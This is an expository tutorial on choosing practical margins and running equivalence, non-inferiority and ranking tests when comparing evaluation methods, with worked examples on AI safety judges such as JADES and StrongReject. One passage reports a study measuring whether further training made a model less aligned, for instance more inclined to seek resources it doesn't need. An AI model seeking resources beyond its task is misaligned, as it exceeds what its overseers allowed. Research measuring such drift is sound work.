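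The true rate, x, is usually unknown in advance. However, the difference between two methods' reported rates is a weighted average of their differences in recall and in false positive rate, with weights x and 1 − x. If neither recall nor false positive rate differs by more than 2 points, the reported rates cannot differ by more than 2 points at any true rate.

An evaluator can beat another by more than the margin and still be inaccurate. Both evaluators in the example overstate the true rate, by 4.4 and 9.8 points. If readers need the reported rate to be within 5 points of the truth, an evaluator with this recall must have a false positive rate below about 6.7%, regardless of how it compares with other evaluators.

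The error can also change with the true rate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a language model to label medical answers as harmful or safe. On answers of known quality, this classifier caught 77% of the harmful ones and mislabeled none of the safe ones. With those error rates, a true rate of 10% would be measured as 7.7%, and 70% as about 54%.

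### Absolute, relative and odds-ratio margins

Two points of agreement can be a small improvement or a very large one, depending on where they start:

| Measure of improvement | From 60% to 62% | From 97% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 points | 2 points |
| Ratio of agreement rates | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Share of errors removed | 5% | 67% |
| Odds ratio | 1.09 | 3.06 |

(The odds are the agreement rate divided by the error rate, and the odds ratio compares the odds after and before.)

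An absolute margin suits decisions in which every error adds the same amount to a cost or a reported number, as in the derivations above. A relative margin suits a reader who wants the reported rate to be within, say, 20% of its true value. This allows 2 points of error at a true rate of 10%, but only 0.2 points at 1%. An odds-ratio margin never requires a rate above 100%. Adding 5 points to 97% would exceed that limit, whereas doubling the odds gives 98.5%. However, odds ratios are hard to connect to a cost, and White and colleagues prefer differences or ratios of rates because an odds-ratio margin is difficult to interpret.

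Whether the margin is expressed as a difference or a ratio can change the conclusion. White and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which treatment fails in 24 of 400 patients on the oral antibiotic and 20 of 400 on the intravenous one. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 4.2, so the data pass the test with a margin of 5 points. But that margin represents an increase from 5% to 10%, which is a ratio of 2. The ratio of the failure rates is 1.20, with an interval from 0.67 to 2.14. Because that interval includes 2, the same data fail the test when the margin is a ratio.

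Li, Quartagno and colleagues found the same conflict in a real fertility trial (*Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials*, 2021). The investigators had expected a 40% success rate with the standard treatment and would accept a rate as low as 27.5% with the new one. One new treatment was non-inferior if that margin was expressed as a ratio of success rates or an odds ratio, but not if it was expressed as a difference or a ratio of failure rates. A margin therefore needs a stated scale, and Li and colleagues warn against ever choosing that scale from the observed comparison.

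Absolute margins can be too generous when scores are high. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* found a median margin of 10 percentage points in trials with yes-or-no outcomes. In trials with an expected success rate above 80%, most margins allowed the odds of success to fall by half or more. For an evaluator with 97% agreement, a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points lets errors rise from 3% to 5%.

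If nobody knows roughly where the scores will fall, the plan can include a rule instead of a single number. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* recommends a "non-inferiority frontier", a curve that gives the tolerable margin for each failure rate of the standard treatment. In the antibiotics trial, the overall failure rate was about 12.5% instead of the expected 5%, and the investigators widened the margin from 5 to 7.5 points with the agreement of the trial's committees. White and colleagues consider such a change legitimate if it depends only on the overall or standard failure rate and not on the difference between treatments. Even then, the change can raise the rate of false claims, so they recommend planning the rule in advance and using a stricter test when the rule applies.

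### Why the margin has to come first

A common procedure uses a 90% confidence interval for the difference between methods A and B, leaving 5% on each side. If the whole interval lies above the practical margin δ, A is better than B by more than the margin. If the whole interval lies between −δ and δ, the two methods are equivalent.

Suppose A leads B by 3 points on 2,000 items, and on 11% of the items exactly one of the two is right. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 1.8 to 4.2 points. After seeing this interval, A's developer picks a margin of 1.5 points and announces that A is practically better, while B's developer picks 4.5 points and announces that the two are equivalent. Both margins sound reasonable, and both developers have followed the procedure.

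Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, consider the extreme case of a researcher who always sets the margin just outside the observed interval. This researcher claims equivalence every time, however different the methods really are. In the paper's simulations, the rate of false claims rose above the intended 5% as the margin depended more on the data.

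Campbell and Gustafson conclude that a valid test needs a margin that is independent of the data, and that setting it before the results are seen is one way to ensure this. In one diabetes trial the sponsor had set no non-inferiority margin, but the US drug regulator accepted non-inferiority after applying its standard margin for insulins. A margin set in advance can still be poorly chosen. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met their pre-set margin of 2 points, but the regulator's advisers judged it too generous. The regulator refused approval, partly because of the margin and partly because of concerns about liver damage. Campbell and Gustafson suggest that an independent party should set the margin, since researchers have an interest in the result.

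When people need some data to set the margin, sample splitting can keep the margin independent of the test data. They divide the items at random, use one part to estimate quantities such as the share of harmful replies, fix the margin, and then test it on the other part. This works only if nobody has looked at the test part before the margin is fixed and nobody changes the margin afterwards. Related items, such as several replies to one question, must stay in the same part. Testing on only 1,000 of the 2,000 items would widen the interval in the example from about 1.2 points either side of the estimate to about 1.7. The margin also still needs a practical justification. If someone chooses 1.5 points only because A beat it easily in the first part, the test will be valid, but passing it won't show that the difference matters in practice.

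### Importance and noise

Many published margins are based on measurement noise rather than on how large a difference must be to matter. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* notes that rerunning a benchmark can move a model's score by 1 to 3 points, and changing the software that runs it can move the score by more than 5. These figures help in planning a comparison, but a difference smaller than the noise may still be worth a lot of money.

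If the noise is larger than δ, the remedy is to add items rather than raise δ, because adding items reduces random noise but doesn't change how important a difference is. Kaplan's earlier study of ways to make language models cheaper to run, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), illustrates this. A judge rated answers from 1 to 7. Rating the same answer again typically moved the score by 0.26 points, while generating a new answer moved it by 0.94. With 220 prompts, the 95% interval for the average difference extended about 0.11 points either side. Kaplan calculates that narrowing this to 0.05 points either side would take about 1,100 prompts.

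Adding items to an evaluation doesn't remove differences between setups. In the disposition-drift study, readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. A claim meant to hold widely therefore needs to be tested in several setups.

Recent studies justify their margins in quite different ways:

- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators.
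- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points, because the gap between its top group of models and the next is 30 to 48 points.
- *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, uses 10 points, the tolerance it had already allowed in defining its difficulty levels. Four models showed a statistically significant gap between the languages, but none of those gaps exceeded 4.8 points.

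None of these margins is based on the consequences of a wrong decision. A margin based on the spread of scores would also grow if the researchers added more varied translations, even though nobody's decision had changed.

Kaplan's earlier study set its equivalence bound at 0.3 rating points before the main run, partly because that was the smallest difference the pilot could resolve and partly because it was smaller than any effect the judge had flagged as noticeable. A model stored at 4-bit precision differed from the original by 0.01 points, and it counted as equivalent because the 95% interval, from −0.10 to 0.12, fell within the bound. A 3-bit version lost 0.70 points, which exceeded the bound.

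The disposition-drift study measures whether further training has made a model less aligned, for example more inclined to seek resources it doesn't need. It uses ±5 percentage points and ±0.3 rating points as reference bounds, but Kaplan states that neither was fixed before the measurements, although 5 points had been the threshold for "no effect" in planning. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, instead of a verdict. A model trained on data that was 75% harmful advice stayed within 3 points of a model trained only on correct advice. This 3-point range excludes variation between servers and holds only when the model reasons before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model was 30 points less aligned.

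### Whether every margin is arbitrary

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that people can rarely justify a margin objectively and so shouldn't build the analysis around one. Like Kaplan, they would report the bound that the data support. If the 95% upper bound on a difference is 4 points, any user whose losses grow with the difference can work out the loss at 4 points and be 95% confident that the real loss is no greater. They show that a single fixed margin is enough when the loss depends only on which side of it the true difference lies. They think such cases are rare, because otherwise people wouldn't find margins so hard to choose.

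A researcher who sets no margin and declares A better because the interval excludes zero has still chosen one, δ = 0, which treats any improvement, however small, as worth switching for. That choice is harder to defend than most of the margins above. A decision to switch has a natural threshold at S / (N · c), but this threshold differs between users, and the researcher who publishes the comparison doesn't know all of them.

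Reporting the verdict over a range of margins deals with this. The table shows these verdicts for the invented comparison and for JADES against StrongReject, using the earlier calculation that treats their items as separate sets.

| Comparison | 90% interval (points) | First method better by more than δ | Undecided | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.8 to 4.2 | δ below 1.8 | δ from 1.8 to 4.2 | δ above 4.2 |
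| JADES and StrongReject | −0.6 to 6.1 | No δ | δ up to 6.1 | δ above 6.1 |

Whenever the true difference lies inside the interval, every verdict in the row is correct, so comparing the interval with several margins does not increase the risk of error. This holds only if the researcher fixed the confidence level before seeing the results. Koobs and Koning offer a method based on e-values, a newer measure of evidence, that lets researchers choose the level afterwards too.

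The range should include margins small enough that equivalence is hard to show. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* also gives results at 5 and 7 points, but methods that are equivalent within 3 points are automatically equivalent within 5 and 7. Results at 1 and 2 points would have been more informative.

Using a range of margins also doesn't make a conclusion planned if it rests on a bound found after the results were seen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls its data-derived margins "exclusion bounds" because they rule out effects above a certain size without treating smaller effects as negligible. Where a bound is too wide to be useful, it treats the result as inconclusive. *PRISM* (2026) uses a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known, so it labels the finding exploratory even though all five intervals fell inside the margin.

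## Testing two evaluation methods against the margin

JADES and StrongReject judged the same 400 replies, so the standard error of the difference between them depends on how often exactly one of them matched the human label. The earlier calculation treated their results as if they came from separate sets of replies.

### The standard error of a paired difference

Suppose evaluators A and B judge the same n items. Each item falls into one of four cells:

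| | B matches the label | B does not match |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the label | Both match | n_A items |
| A does not match | n_B items | Neither matches |

The discordant items are the n_A + n_B items on which exactly one evaluator matches. Score each item +1 if only A matches, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these paired differences is the gap between the two agreement rates:

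D = (n_A − n_B) / n.

The squared difference is 1 for a discordant item and 0 for any other, so the squares average (n_A + n_B)/n. Subtracting D² gives the variance of the paired differences. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

SE = √( [ (n_A + n_B)/n − D² ] / n ).

Suppose A leads by 10 items out of 1,000. The standard error of that lead is 0.3 points if A alone matched on 10 items and B alone on none, but 1.4 points if A alone matched on 110 and B alone on 100. For evaluators that give marks instead of verdicts, Miller recommends the general form of this calculation, the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by √n.

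The usual test for a table like this is McNemar's, which divides n_A − n_B by √(n_A + n_B). It tests whether the two evaluators differ at all, without using a margin, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that they are equivalent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that shrinking a model has barely reduced its accuracy.

A paired test needs results matched item by item. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should hand a task to a tool, the researchers had answers to 5,000 problems under each condition but had not linked them across conditions, so they had to test equivalence within 5 points on the averages of three runs. They acknowledge that a paired test on the individual problems would have been stronger and would have needed no further model calls.

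### Reading three claims from one interval

Let L and U be the lower and upper ends of the 90% confidence interval, D − 1.645·SE and D + 1.645·SE. Each claim about A then has its own null hypothesis and its own condition on the interval:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Condition for making the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A is superior by the margin | θ_A − θ_B ≤ δ | L > δ |
| A is non-inferior to B | θ_A − θ_B ≤ −δ | L > −δ |
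| A and B are equivalent | θ_A − θ_B ≤ −δ or θ_A − θ_B ≥ δ | L > −δ and U < δ |

Statisticians call the procedure in the last row two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test rules out that A is worse by δ or more, and the other rules out that A is better by δ or more. Each test has a 5% error rate, which is why the procedure uses a 90% interval. The chance of falsely claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, because A can't be both better and worse by δ or more. If A is really better by that much, a false claim requires an error in the second test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the first test if A is really worse by that much.

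If the interval contains δ, the data don't show whether A's lead exceeds the margin, though they may still show that A is non-inferior. If the interval contains both −δ and δ, the data settle none of the three claims.

Two methods can be equivalent even when the interval for their difference excludes zero, as long as the interval lies within the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two models on a 5-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, and the margin was 0.25. Listeners therefore rated one model slightly higher, but the two were equivalent. The small language gaps in *NOLLI* were also significant but within the margin, and a paired test on 900 puzzles with matching English and Korean versions showed equivalence too.

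*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applied a paired TOST to pass-or-fail verdicts on 635 rules, with a 5-point margin fixed in advance. One cheaper setup, built on GPT-5.3-chat, was equivalent to GPT-5.2. It was equivalent to Opus 4.6 only at a margin of 7 points, so the researchers did not claim that result. The best setup built on GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12 points. Low statistical power could hardly produce a false success here, because a small test has a wide interval, which makes equivalence harder to claim. The researchers instead cite the failures as evidence that the one success did not come from low power. A more serious limit, which they also point out, is that each setup ran only once, so the intervals leave out the variation between runs.

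A team that makes several equivalence claims at once has to allow for the extra chances of error. *PRISM* made five, so it divided the 5% error rate among them and used 98% intervals instead of 90% ones.

### What JADES's lead can prove

Mu's published agreement rates put n_A − n_B at 11 (about 369 matches against 358), but the number of discordant replies could range from 11 to 73. The minimum assumes that JADES matched every label that StrongReject matched. JADES failed on 31 replies and StrongReject on 42, so there would be 73 discordant replies if the two never failed on the same one.

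| Discordant replies | JADES only | StrongReject only | Standard error | 90% interval | p-value, lead above 0 | p-value, lead above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.4 to 4.1 | 0.0004 | 0.18 |
| 41 | 26 | 15 | 1.59 | 0.1 to 5.4 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 73 | 42 | 31 | 2.13 | −0.8 to 6.3 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

(Standard errors and intervals are in percentage points, and the p-values are one-sided. They rest on a normal approximation, which is rough when only 11 replies are discordant.)

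Whether JADES has any lead at all depends on the missing count of discordant replies. On a conventional two-sided test, the lead is significant if at most 31 replies are discordant and not significant if 33 or more are. The count must be odd because it is 11 plus twice the number of replies that only StrongReject got right. With 41 discordant replies, the 90% interval just excludes zero, but the 95% interval, from −0.4 to 5.9, includes it.

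The data do not establish that JADES leads StrongReject by more than 2 points, because even the most favourable overlap gives a p-value of 0.18. They do not establish equivalence within 2 points either, since the estimated difference of 2.75 lies outside the margin. For every possible overlap, however, JADES is non-inferior to StrongReject at a margin of 2 points, because the lower end of the interval never falls below −0.8. Somebody who could use either evaluator at the same cost therefore has good reason to pick JADES, even though nobody has shown that it is practically better.

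The other dataset leads to the same conclusions. JADES led by about 7 of the 330 replies, or 2.1 points, and the discordant count is between 7 and 39, so the standard error is between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Across that range, the lead is too close to 2 to prove superiority by 2 points, but non-inferiority holds. Pooling the two datasets gives a lead of 2.5 points on 730 replies, which is still too small to prove superiority by that margin.

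Pairing helps only to the extent that the evaluators fail on the same replies. If JADES and StrongReject erred independently of each other, about 66 of the 400 replies would be discordant, and the standard error would be about 2.0 points, the same as for separate sets. Miller recommends publishing the correlation between two sets of results, because readers can combine it with the two separate standard errors:

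SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B ).

A correlation of 0.39 would have told Mu's readers that 41 replies were discordant.

### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose A's true lead is Δ and a share q of items is discordant. The standard error is then √((q − Δ²)/n). A researcher claims superiority by the margin when D exceeds δ by at least 1.645 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time (80% power), the true lead has to lie another 0.842 standard errors higher. So Δ − δ must equal 2.487 standard errors, which gives

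n = 2.487² · (q − Δ²) / (Δ − δ)².

Miller's sample-size formula has the same structure, but it is for a two-sided test against zero, so the whole lead appears in the denominator instead of the part above the margin. That makes a big difference, as the figures for q = 10% show:

| Claim to be proved | True lead | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Lead above 0 | 2.75 points | 810 |
| Lead above 2 points | 2.75 points | 10,900 |
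| Lead above 2 points | 4 points | 1,520 |
| Non-inferiority within 2 points | 0 | 1,550 |
| Equivalence within 2 points | 0 | 2,140 |
| Equivalence within 2 points | 1 point | 6,180 |

Proving that JADES leads by more than 2 points takes about 13 times as many items as proving that it leads at all, because its lead exceeds the margin by only 0.75 points. With 400 items, the chance of proving a lead of more than 2 points is about 12%, and it reaches 80% only if the true lead is nearly 6 points. If the true lead is exactly 2 points, no number of items will raise the chance above 5%.

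Human labels for 10,900 replies would be expensive, but when verdicts and labels are yes-or-no, only the replies on which the evaluators disagree affect the difference between them. A team can therefore run both evaluators on 10,900 unlabelled replies and pay for labels only on the 1,090 or so where the verdicts differ. It also learns q before buying any labels, so it can set the sample size without guessing.

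Averaging several verdicts per item can also reduce the number of items needed, because it removes some of the noise between runs. Mu ran the judge model at a temperature of 1.0, where its verdicts can change from run to run, so some discordant replies may reflect chance rather than the evaluators' methods. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to under 8. Repeats don't remove the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

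### The alternative annotator test

Sometimes the alternative to an automated judge is a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a language model may replace human annotators. It requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. There is no set of correct answers, so the other annotators serve as the reference:

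1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the annotator left out.
2. Count the items on which the model's share is at least as high as the annotator's. Call this proportion ρ_model. Then count the items on which the annotator's share is at least as high as the model's, and call this ρ_human. Ties count towards both.
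3. Use a paired t-test to test the null hypothesis that ρ_model ≤ ρ_human − ε, where ε is a tolerance fixed by the researcher.
4. Repeat for every annotator, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues describe a rejection in step 3 as a significant advantage for the model once the researcher takes costs into account. In the terms used here, it shows non-inferiority. Ties count towards both proportions and cancel when we subtract, so ρ_human − ρ_model is the share of items on which the human was strictly closer to the group minus the share on which the model was. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that this difference, the model's net loss against the human, is smaller than ε.

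A model can therefore pass even if it is worse than every annotator. Suppose that, against each of three annotators, the model is closer to the group on 20% of 200 items, the annotator is closer on 30%, and the rest are ties, so the model loses by a net 10 points. With ε = 0.2, each p-value is about 0.02, which is still significant after the correction, so the model counts as beating all three.

The test allows a tolerance, ε, because a model is much cheaper than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, but they accept any value the researcher can justify. They based their guidance partly on cost and annotator reliability, and partly on the pass rates in their own data. Nearly every model they examined passed when ε was above 0.3, and every model failed on all but one dataset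 when ε was below 0.05. A team that adopts the default values without working out how much harm a wrong label would do is therefore using a margin chosen partly because it separates models.

The test covered six models from 2024 on ten datasets, though two of the models could not process the images in two of the datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on each of eight datasets. All six passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews. None passed on SummEval, where experts rate summaries, or on MT-Bench, where they choose the better of two chatbot conversations. Of the ten datasets, MT-Bench is closest to what automated judges do in AI evaluation. Adding four worked examples to the instructions let two models pass on SummEval.

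The SummEval results also showed a weakness in the test. On consistency, one of the dataset's four aspects, the human experts gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 had the weakest correlation with human ratings across the dataset, but it scored far above the other models on consistency because it gave the top mark about as often as the experts did. Calderon and colleagues admit that a model that always gave the top mark would pass, since nearly every item would be a tie.

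Safety evaluation is especially prone to this problem because violations are often rare. If three annotators all label the same 5 of 100 replies as harmful and a judge calls every reply harmless, the judge ties with each annotator on 95 replies and loses on 5, for a net loss of 5 points. At ε = 0.1 the p-value is about 0.012 for each annotator, so the judge passes even though it caught no violations. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The 5 harmful replies together then count as much as the 95 harmless ones, so the net loss becomes 50 points and the judge fails.

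The test is also easy to run with too little data. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), each of the 288 annotators rated only 10 pairs, too few to give any single comparison with an annotator enough statistical power. The paper instead reported ρ_model averaged over all annotators, the measure Calderon and colleagues recommend for comparing one judge with another. That average has no margin or test of its own. Even if two judges both pass the original test, the difference between them still needs its own paired interval.

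Other procedures compare whole panels. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) applies TOST to agreement among annotators before and after a model replaces one of them. Its margin is a fraction of the natural variation among the humans, such as 0.5 or 0.8, so the test is more lenient when the humans disagree more. Calderon and colleagues instead recommend a smaller ε for unreliable annotators, which is safer because careless annotators shouldn't make it easier to replace people with a model. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is explicitly a non-inferiority test on the agreement of a mixed panel. Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that the model would pass on another.

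*AltRA-Test* also states that its test cannot detect errors the model shares with the human annotators. The alternative annotator test has the same limit. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their measure always gives the majority label, even where the majority is wrong.

### Fault-tolerant evaluation

Testing an estimator that predicts a model's full benchmark score from a few items calls for a different design, because labelling the whole benchmark reveals the true score. In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) compared random sampling, which labels items chosen at random, with active testing, which chooses the items predicted to be most informative. They used ten datasets, five with older image and text classifiers and five with GPT-4o mini on multiple-choice questions. For each number of labelled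 items from 1 to 100, they ran each estimator 100 times with different random seeds and compared the estimates with the true score.

Researchers usually judge such estimators by their root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance from the truth, or by a t-test of whether the average estimate differs from the truth. Zhu and colleagues found that the two criteria favoured different estimators in 22 of 30 comparisons. With 60 labels from DBpedia, a text classification dataset, active testing had an RMSE of 0.7 points and random sampling 1.4. Yet the average estimate differed significantly from the truth for active testing (p = 5 × 10⁻³⁸) and not for random sampling. Active testing was consistently off by a small amount (about 0.6 points, judging from the reported figures), and its estimates varied so little that even this small error was statistically significant.

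Their alternative is a TOST on the bias, which is the average estimate over N runs minus the true score. If s is the standard deviation of the estimates and t is the critical value of the t distribution (about 1.66 for 100 runs), an estimator passes at tolerance ε when

|bias| + t · s/√N < ε.

If the user fixes ε, this is a sound test of whether the bias is small enough to ignore. Zhu and colleagues go further and say that ε limits the combined effect of bias and variance. But the experimenter chooses N, and each extra run takes only computing time once the labels exist. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so any estimator with a bias below ε will eventually pass, however high its variance.

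A user, by contrast, runs the estimator once. On the physics questions, random sampling with 20 labels had an RMSE of 12.6 points. The reported figures imply a bias of about 0.9 points and a second term of about 2.1, so random sampling would pass at any tolerance above 3 points, even though a single run would usually be wrong by much more than that. It would be more useful to test the share of runs that land within δ of the truth, or the difference between two estimators' average absolute errors. Extra runs would then make the measurement more precise without changing the standard the estimator has to meet.

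Zhu and colleagues also offer an algorithm that chooses the tolerance automatically, so that users don't have to. It searches for the smallest value, δ*, at which the two estimators receive different verdicts for some number of labels. For each candidate δ, it sets the tolerance to

ε = δ + t · s/√N.

Substituting this into the condition for passing gives |bias| + t · s/√N < δ + t · s/√N. The t · s/√N terms cancel, which leaves |bias| < δ. The algorithm therefore compares the observed bias with δ without accounting for uncertainty. An estimator whose true bias is exactly δ would pass about half the time, instead of the 5% that TOST is supposed to guarantee.

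Another problem with δ* is that its reported value comes from the search's stopping rule. On the physics questions, the algorithm returned 0.0078, or about 0.8 points, which Zhu and colleagues describe as an effective balance between too strict and too lenient. The search starts with the range from 0 to 1, halves it each time, and stops when the range is narrower than 0.01, so the smallest value it can return is 1/128, or 0.0078. A longer search might have found a smaller value.

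Even a more precise search would not give a practical margin, because the algorithm uses the results to choose a tolerance at which the estimators differ. It therefore almost always finds a difference if one exists. The people who will use the estimate have to decide whether a bias of 0.8 points matters.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that A beats B by more than δ, which tests of this kind do not. It combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference was before the data came in, to give a posterior distribution. The posterior probabilities that the difference is above δ, between −δ and δ, or below −δ add up to one. Bayesian statisticians call the middle range the region of practical equivalence, a term the psychologist John Kruschke did much to popularise.

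If 41 replies are discordant and 26 of them favour JADES, the posterior probability that JADES leads by more than 2 points is about 67%. The probability that the two methods are practically equivalent is about 32%, and the probability that StrongReject leads by more than 2 points is about 0.2%. These figures are based on a prior that treats every split of the replies into "JADES only", "StrongReject only" and "the rest" as equally likely.

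In *Time for a Change* (2017), a tutorial on comparing machine learning classifiers, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues argued for this approach and treated accuracy differences of under 1 point as practically equivalent. Its advocates say that people want to know these probabilities and often mistake p-values for them. The analysis also treats superiority and equivalence alike, so neither is favored as the default.

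The main objection is that the result depends on the prior. Somebody who doubts that evaluators differ much might use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. With that prior and the same data, the probability that JADES leads by more than 2 points falls from 67% to about 40%. With 10,900 replies and the same observed lead, both priors would give about 99%. The choice of prior therefore matters most in small comparisons, where people most want help. A high posterior probability also doesn't by itself limit how often a team will make false claims over many comparisons, and the result still depends on δ.

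Specialists disagree about how much the choice of method matters. In *Decisions about equivalence* (2021), Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared TOST, the region of practical equivalence and Bayes factors, which measure how far the data favour one hypothesis over another. They preferred Bayes factors because the other two methods rarely detected equivalence in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson replied that the three methods give almost the same answers once each is set to the same rate of false claims. Similarly, in the running example, requiring a 95% posterior probability of a lead above δ is nearly the same as requiring L > δ when the prior has little influence.

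The Bayesian version is most useful when somebody has to act before the evidence is conclusive. In the earlier example of a company considering a switch of evaluators, the saving grows in proportion to the true difference, and the switch breaks even at 2 points. To maximise its expected saving, the company should switch whenever the average of the posterior distribution exceeds 2 points, even if the probability that JADES is practically better is below 95%. That average is 2.7 points with the first prior, so the company should switch to JADES, but 1.7 points with the sceptical prior, so it should keep StrongReject. A researcher who wants to publish the claim that JADES is practically better can wait for more labels instead of settling for a probability of 67%.

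## Choosing the best of several methods with a stated probability of being right

Mu compared six evaluators, which make 15 pairs. Someone who tests every pair against the margin may get no conclusive results and still have to choose an evaluator. Ranking and selection always selects one method, and statisticians choose the number of items so that the selection is rarely wrong.

### Why the gap needs a lower limit

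Take the simplest case, two evaluators that each judge their own n items and agree with the reference labels about 90% of the time. The variance of a single result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the user picks the evaluator with the higher observed score, and the true gap between them is g, picking the better one 95% of the time requires

n = 2 · 1.645² · 0.09 / g²

items per evaluator. That is about 1,220 items for a gap of 2 points, 122,000 for a gap of 0.2 points and 12 million for a gap of 0.02. Nobody knows g in advance and it could be smaller still, so no fixed number of items is enough for every case.

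Hong and colleagues describe a 2016 procedure that avoids this and selects the best method with the stated probability whenever there is a single best one. It keeps sampling for as long as the gap between methods requires, so nobody can know beforehand how many samples it will need, and it may never stop if two methods tie exactly.

In *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, Bechhofer (1954) used an indifference zone to avoid the problem. His procedure only has to detect gaps of δ or more, so a finite number of items is enough. He offered the procedure as an alternative to the analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages are all equal.

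### The sample size and the least favourable configuration

Bechhofer's procedure runs each of k methods on n items and selects the method with the highest average result. The derivation of n assumes that each method has its own set of items, that the averages are normally distributed, and that individual results have the same known variance σ² for every method.

Let b be the method that is truly best, let θ_i be the true score of method i, and let Y_i be its observed score. The choice is wrong if any rival's observed score is higher than Y_b. A difference between two observed scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n), so the quantity

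Z_i = [ (Y_i − Y_b) − (θ_i − θ_b) ] / ( σ√(2/n) )

follows a standard normal distribution. It measures how far luck favoured rival i over the best method. The rival stays behind as long as

Z_i < (θ_b − θ_i) / ( σ√(2/n) ).

The best method leads by at least δ, so the right-hand side is at least δ / (σ√(2/n)). The selection is therefore correct whenever the largest of the k − 1 values of Z_i is below that number. Let h be the value that the largest Z_i stays below with 95% probability. Setting δ / (σ√(2/n)) equal to h and solving for n gives

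n = 2h²σ² / δ².

Any two of the Z_i have a correlation of ½ because they share the same Y_b, and h accounts for this. It is 1.645 for two methods, about 2.23 for six and about 2.42 for ten. Comparing ten methods instead of six therefore takes only about 17% more items per method.

For six evaluators with about 90% agreement, a margin of 2 points and 95% confidence, n is about 2,250 items, but JailbreakQR has only 400. Solving the same formula for δ shows that 400 items are enough for the guarantee only if the best evaluator leads by at least 4.7 points. If it leads each of the others by exactly 2 points, it scores highest on 400 items only about 56% of the time.

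If all six evaluators judge the same items, the same 2,250 labels can be used for all of them, and pairing can reduce the number further. Suppose 10% of items are discordant for every pair of evaluators. The variance of a paired difference is then about 0.10 instead of 2σ² = 0.18, and about 1,250 items are enough. Under the same assumption, testing on 400 items would identify the best evaluator about 70% of the time.

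The derivation treated every rival as exactly δ behind the best method, as when one evaluator is at 90%, five are at 88% and δ is 2 percentage points. Bechhofer called this the least favourable configuration. In any other arrangement that the guarantee covers, at least one rival is further behind, so the chance of a correct selection is higher.

*A Review of Sequential Decision Making via Simulation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that procedures that plan for the worst case are conservative and may require more samples than anyone can collect. If four of the five rivals were too weak to realistically overtake the best evaluator by luck, 1,220 separate items per evaluator would be enough instead of 2,250. The user can't know this before collecting results, but procedures that work in rounds can take advantage of it as the results arrive.

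### Unknown and unequal variances

Bechhofer's formula needs σ in advance. For yes-or-no verdicts a rough guess at the agreement rate supplies it, and σ² can never exceed 0.25. For evaluators that give marks, the variance is harder to guess and may differ greatly between methods. Yosef Rinott's procedure of 1978 estimates the variances in a first stage and uses them to set the size of the second. Hong and colleagues give the steps:

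1. Fix the margin δ, the confidence level and a first-stage size n₀ of at least 2.
2. Run every method on n₀ items and calculate the sample variance S_i² of each method's results.
3. Set each method's total number of items to N_i = h_R² · S_i² / δ², rounded up, or to n₀ if that is larger.
4. Run method i on N_i − n₀ further items.
5. Select the method with the highest average over all of its N_i items.

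The constant h_R depends on the number of methods, n₀ and the confidence level, and users look it up in tables or calculate it numerically. Because h_R includes the factor of 2 that appears separately in Bechhofer's formula, it should be compared with √2 · 2.23, or about 3.16, for six methods. With n₀ = 100, h_R is about 3.32. Part of the increase comes from having to estimate the variances, and a smaller first stage would raise h_R further.

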